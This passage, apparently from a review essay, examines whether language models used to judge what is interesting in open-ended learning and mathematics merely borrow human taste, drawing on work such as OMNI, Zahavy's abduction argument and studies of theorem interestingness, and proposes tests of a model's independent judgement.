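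In Poincaré's account, mathematicians find a combination beautiful when its parts fit together so well that the mind can take in the whole without effort. Minds differ in how much they can take in, so what they find beautiful may differ too. People may value short, general theorems partly because they can't remember a million separate cases, and a machine that could remember them might have less use for such theorems. A defender can reply that a larger memory is still finite, while the cases go on forever. The machine would eventually need general theorems, but they might differ from the ones people use.

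Evidence on whether endless discovery needs a human standard is hard to find because every community studied so far is human. Even the three proof libraries that partly share a standard belong to much the same mathematical tradition. Separate traditions would be better evidence. The Maya, for example, developed a zero without contact with the mathematicians of Asia, but they had the same kind of brain and also needed to count days.

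Biologists face a similar difficulty. Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life ran again, human-level intelligence would probably not evolve. Ecoffet and colleagues consider the evidence from isolated places such as Australia and from laboratory evolution inconclusive. Researchers can, however, rerun a program, and Ecoffet and colleagues propose running an open-ended search for a while, then splitting it into copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. For mathematics, it would also be useful to compare machines that never shared a history, because copies inherit whatever the search found before the split. Researchers could vary the machines' axioms, memory and learning methods, and give none of them access to human textbooks.

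They would then have to compare any agreement with chance. Suppose two machines consider the same 10,000 concepts and each keeps 100. If they chose at random, they would share one concept on average (100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1), so sharing 40 would be remarkable. But if the overlap fell to 2 when one machine was given a thousand times more memory, the original agreement probably came from the machines' similar limits.

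A more direct test would be to give the concepts one machine rates highest to another machine and measure how much they shorten the second machine's proofs. Concepts that helped very different machines would have some general value, even if no person found them interesting. People would still have built all the machines, so the test couldn't exclude human influence completely, but it would exclude much more than a comparison of human libraries would.

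The thousand-year archive would be evidence of the same kind. People could search it for solutions to their unsolved problems once they had matched its definitions to theirs. They could also see which familiar concepts appeared and how much the machine had built on them. If the machine had found primes in the first hour and never used them again, the agreement would be shallow. If it had reconstructed most of an undergraduate curriculum, that would be much better evidence for a general standard than anything available now. An archive with nothing familiar in it would be harder to interpret, because the machine and human mathematicians might each have found a different small part of what is interesting by a general standard.

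## Whether a model trained on human data only borrows its sense of interest

The experiment with separately developed machines is still only a proposal. For now, open-ended systems that need a judge of interest mostly use language models, which learned from what people wrote. It is tempting to say that such a model only borrows its sense of interest, but this could mean several things:

- *Origin*: the model got its sense of interest from people.
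- *Content*: its verdicts are only what people would say anyway.
- *Dependence*: it can't revise its standard unless people do it.
- *Authority*: its verdicts are evidence of what people think, and give nobody a further reason to pursue an idea.

### Where a taste comes from and what it is worth

A model trained on human data does get its sense of interest from people, but people didn't create their own taste from nothing either. Evolution gave them curiosity, and their parents, teachers and books supplied much of the rest. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives the example of Kepler, whose work drew on a Neoplatonic belief that the Sun belonged at the centre. Kepler took this belief from a philosophy more than a thousand years old, but it helped lead him to laws of planetary motion that no Neoplatonist had known.

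Suppose a doctoral student starts with exactly their supervisor's taste. Ten years later, the student may enjoy problems the supervisor finds dull, have dropped a favourite method after seeing it fail, and have a good enough record that other people ask for advice. The student's taste still came from the supervisor, but the claims about content, dependence and authority would then all be false, so each needs its own evidence. *Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) draws a similar distinction for scientific diagrams. People with bodies developed the conventions for drawing them, but it doesn't follow that a system needs a body to reason with them.

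Taken literally, the claim about content is false of models too. Few of the research proposals in *IdeaTaste* matched what people went on to do, and Gemini filled some of its Picbreeder archives with soda cans. But the available evidence suggests that people's choices were better. A more careful version of the claim is that a model's judgments are good only when they match people's. Even this depends on which people are asked, and when. A model might predict what experts would think of a problem after working on it for a year, before any expert had done that work. The content of the model's judgment would be entirely human, even though no person had reached it yet.

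A judge's authority depends on its record. Suppose experts reject 100 research ideas, a model recommends 20 of them, and somebody then tries all 100, of which 10 succeed. If 2 of the model's 20 succeed, the success rate is 10%, the same as for the other 80, and its recommendations have added no information to the experts' verdict. If 6 of the 20 succeed and only 4 of the other 80, the rates are 30% and 5%. People choosing projects would then have a reason to consider the model's recommendations even when the experts disagree, wherever its taste came from.

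*What makes a theorem interesting?* contains a weak result of this kind. Gangloff took 4,244 papers and tried to predict which of their theorems later papers would cite by number. The authors' own choices, such as which results to state in the introduction, gave an AUROC of 0.625, where guessing gives 0.5. A language model's ratings, combined with features of the theorems, raised this by 0.025, so the ratings helped to add information that the authors' choices didn't provide. But the papers dated from 2010 to 2018, so the model may have been trained on some of the later papers that cited them. The citations it helped to predict were also human choices.

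### Experience and stakes

The comparison with the student fails because the student's taste changed through doing research. People test their taste against their own experience, and a researcher who chooses a poor problem may lose three years to it. A language model can rate the same problem highly, but the project's failure has no effect on it. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so its next rating will be no better unless somebody puts the failure in its prompt or retrains it.

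Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, argue that such a cost is necessary for some discoveries. They propose that a system can generate a truly new axiom only if

∂E/∂ε > 0

where ε is the size of the system's error and E is the physical cost of the operation that produced it. In other words, a worse error must cost more. A language model with fixed weights doesn't meet this condition, because a wrong answer takes no more energy to produce than a right one. They also cite a test in which a large Llama model solved all the familiar physics problems but only 17% of the unfamiliar ones. Its uncertainty about which word to write next was almost the same in both cases.

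Energy seems to be the wrong quantity to measure. A person with a false theory of the planets doesn't burn noticeably more calories than one with a true theory. The hardships that Balani and Panda describe in the lives of physicists, such as years of failed attempts and professional isolation, aren't a matter of energy either. What matters is whether errors lead to revision, and in reinforcement learning they can. The Llama result shows only that one measure of the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors on those tasks, not that the model could never find a new axiom.

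People and models still learn different things from their mistakes. A model trained on problems with checkable answers learns whether its answers were right, but it could solve ten thousand such problems without learning whether any of them was worth solving. A researcher slowly learns whether a problem was worth solving, as other people use the result or ignore it. But having a career at stake can distort a researcher's taste as well as improve it, because someone who needs a job has a reason to choose a fashionable topic. A model has no career to protect, although it may have absorbed the same fashions from its training text.

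### What teaches a person may not teach a machine

Herrmann and Schmidhuber make a more specific criticism of using language models as judges. They accept that OMNI has worked in practice, but give three reasons for doubting that it will keep working as a system moves towards general intelligence.

People and machines learn differently. OMNI in effect uses a language model to predict what a human would want to learn next, and even a perfect prediction could be a poor guide for training a machine. A person can learn a lot from one well-chosen example, while a neural network may need thousands of examples that a person would find unbearably repetitive. The synonym test in Crafter, where GPT-3 labeled "gather wood" as boring, showed this problem on a small scale.

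Herrmann and Schmidhuber also argue that language models have no special insight into what they could still learn. People often call a subject interesting because they feel there is more to find in it. A language model, on their account, has no such feeling and can only assess material from the outside. The evidence on introspection is mixed. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, cites a study in which models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models could, but only on simple tasks similar to those in training. People are also poor at introspection, and confidently give false explanations of what they have done. Predicting one's next answer is also different from predicting what one could learn with more study.

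This objection matters less for OMNI than for a model that trains itself, because OMNI's judge and learner are separate programs. Being able to inspect itself wouldn't help GPT-3 decide whether the agent in Crafter was ready to make a pickaxe. Herrmann and Schmidhuber are more concerned with systems that learn from what they generate, such as a language model that writes its own training data. If such a model can't identify what it doesn't yet understand, it may keep choosing material that teaches it nothing.

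Their remaining reason is that an autonomous system will eventually reach fields that people have never explored. Human intuition may not help there, and a language model may then be unable to tell a promising direction from a dead end. This is their most serious objection, because describing the learner better or understanding human opinion better would not solve the problem. But their own approach forecasts progress from past progress, so it also has little to work with at the start of a new field.

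Zhang and colleagues' paper answers some of this criticism, although they wrote it three years earlier. Because OMNI also considers the agent's learning progress, the agent spends little time practicing tasks that would teach a person but not the agent. This doesn't prevent the opposite mistake, in which the language model labels a useful task as boring.

An outside judge can also detect things that a measure of progress misses. Zhang and colleagues imagine a robot that has learned to handle delicate objects but has never succeeded in peeling an egg. Its measured learning progress on that task is therefore zero, and the task looks too hard. A language model given the robot's history might recognise that it was nearly ready and only needed more attempts. In preliminary tests, GPT-3 and GPT-4 could also adjust what they rated as interesting when given figures on an agent's performance.

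The results so far favour Zhang and colleagues. OMNI's agents learned more tasks than agents guided by learning progress alone, while Herrmann and Schmidhuber have not yet tested their forecasts on an agent choosing tasks. But OMNI's tasks involved things people know a great deal about, such as gathering wood and working in kitchens. Its success is good evidence that human judgement helps an agent learn familiar tasks, but very little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

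### Whether language models can find new premises

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack something more basic than good judgement. The argument uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three types. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a case, or a new rule, that would explain it. Zahavy applies this to Einstein's general theory of relativity:

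1. Induction couldn't have produced the theory, because there was almost no error in the existing theory to learn from. Newton's law of gravity was extremely accurate. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers explained it by an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan.
2. Deduction couldn't have produced the theory's premises, because deduction needs premises to start from.
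3. Einstein therefore needed abduction, and achieved it by imagining physical experiences. A person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and a person in an accelerating box in space would feel as if gravity were present. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent.
4. Language models handle words about the physical world without any experience of it, so they can't make this jump.

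Zahavy accepts that a current model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if given Einstein's premises. To come up with the premises itself, a model would need a simulated world in which it could intervene, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable to see what happens. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes a similar setup in which a language model can request a short video of an imagined scene and use it in its reasoning.

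The argument is mainly about proposing ideas, but it also concerns interest. Einstein spent years on gravity although the data gave him no reason to, partly because he found it unacceptable for physics to be divided between forces acting at a distance and continuous fields. Zahavy expects a language model to struggle here because the signal was so weak. A system that looked for compression progress might also have chosen badly, because adding the hypothetical planet Vulcan would have been a small change to Newton's theory, while curved space complicated the theory before it simplified anything.

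Several replies dispute the link between abduction and bodily experience. Balani and Panda point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. Classical physics implied that a hot object would emit infinite energy, and Planck avoided this result by changing a mathematical assumption, without imagining himself falling or floating. They also use the case to argue that induction wasn't enough, which is less convincing because they say Planck already had a formula that fitted the measurements. They report another reply, by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from quantum theory. However, that kind of quantum theory didn't exist in 1915, so somebody had to invent its premises too.

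Farmer describes a case in which a researcher gave a multimodal model a diagram from a theory of gravitational waves. The model proposed, and then verified, that the theory's central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies. Farmer presents this only as evidence that such a discovery is possible without a body, and proposes a benchmark to measure how often it happens. Even if the model made the connection by itself, someone else chose the diagram.

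Gangloff doubts that there is a single jump, at least in mathematics. New concepts may come from borrowing an idea from physics, as when mathematicians adapted entropy to classify abstract systems, or from a difficult problem, as when Galois's work on equations led to group theory. They may also come from studying a familiar practice. In 1936 Alan Turing described what a human clerk does when calculating by fixed rules, and his description became the mathematical definition of a computer.

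Gangloff suggests that current systems stall at this last kind of discovery. A program can propose many definitions and score each one by the theorems it leads to, but someone has to tell it what kind of thing to define. Turing had no list of possible definitions of computation to choose from, and first had to notice that a clerk's routine was worth defining. If this is right, a model could be an excellent judge of the options it is given and still miss a more interesting one because nobody had listed it. Gangloff acknowledges that the explanation based on how current models work is a conjecture.

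These replies make it hard to accept that language models are structurally incapable of abduction. The history of relativity shows how one person found new premises, but it can't establish that there is no other way to find them. Mathematical proofs of impossibility depend on their assumptions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) finds that under the assumptions of an earlier theory of why models make false statements, no learning algorithm could discover anything, so it changes those assumptions. Zahavy may still be right about what models do at present. As late as November 2026, *What makes a theorem interesting?* described AI's contributions to mathematics as work towards fixed objectives in a largely fixed framework.

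### Tests for a sense of one's own

Where a model's taste came from doesn't settle how good it is, so researchers need to test what the model can do with it. One test is whether the model judges well on work that appeared after its training data ends, because it can't have read other people's verdicts on that work. *What makes a theorem interesting?* comes closest to running this test. It used a language model to predict which results authors would put in their papers' introductions. On 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the model's release, its AUROC was 0.027 higher than on papers from 2010 to 2018 in the same categories.

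The model was therefore not just remembering verdicts. But the correct answers were the authors' own choices, so the model could succeed only by agreeing with people. Authors' preferences also seem to have changed little, so a judge could do well by assuming that people still like what they liked before. Weights that Gangloff had fitted to features of the older papers worked about as well on the new papers as weights fitted to the new papers themselves.

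A test based on history could use later success as the standard instead. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI system can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. Researchers could similarly test judgement by asking a model trained only on old texts to assess a mixture of ideas from the period. A model with no knowledge of anything after 1913 might compare continental drift, which most geologists rejected for decades, with the search for the nonexistent planet Vulcan. The ideas would have to include plenty of failures, or a model that rated every idea highly would pass.

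Such models exist, but keeping later knowledge out of them is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests its model on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It finds that models of this type generally stay within their cutoff dates, but that one of its measures can't rule out leaks. Even a correct answer about an event before 1913 might come from a modern account in the training data. A single modern geology textbook could spoil the test on continental drift.

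A harder test is whether a model can depart from human opinion and prove to be right. The nearest cases concern what is true rather than what is interesting. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro helped show that certain interactions between gravitons, hypothetical particles of gravity, can occur, although physicists had long assumed that they couldn't. Both results are impressive departures from what experts believed, but neither shows that a model can recognise an interesting question that people have overlooked. People already considered the conjecture worth settling, and the announcement of the graviton result describes the model as helping with research that people led.

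To test a model's sense of interest, researchers would have to carry out ideas that experts reject, including some the model recommends and some it doesn't. *IdeaTaste* identified many proposals unlike anything people did, but its reviewers only forecast whether the proposals would succeed. Researchers would also need to count the failures, because a model that often contradicts experts will sometimes be right by luck, and one famous success would prove little. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* derives a limit on the expected number of discoveries a model makes for each falsehood it produces at the edge of what is known.

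A model could also show some independence by changing its criteria in response to results. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system comes closest, because it revised its measures of interestingness based on what they had led to. But only items from a human list counted, and the system could not revise the list. The preliminary tests in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 adjusted their judgements to an agent's results have a similar limit, because the researchers had told the models what the agent should achieve.

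It would be more impressive if a system stopped valuing items on its list because it noticed that they no longer helped it prove anything new. It would still be relying on another standard that people had given it, usefulness in proofs, but people are in the same position. A mathematician can give up a favourite subject after years of disappointing results only because they still care about something else, such as understanding or the respect of colleagues, and they didn't choose to care about those things from nothing either. The test can therefore show how much of an inherited standard a model can revise, but no model or person could pass a version that required them to start without one.
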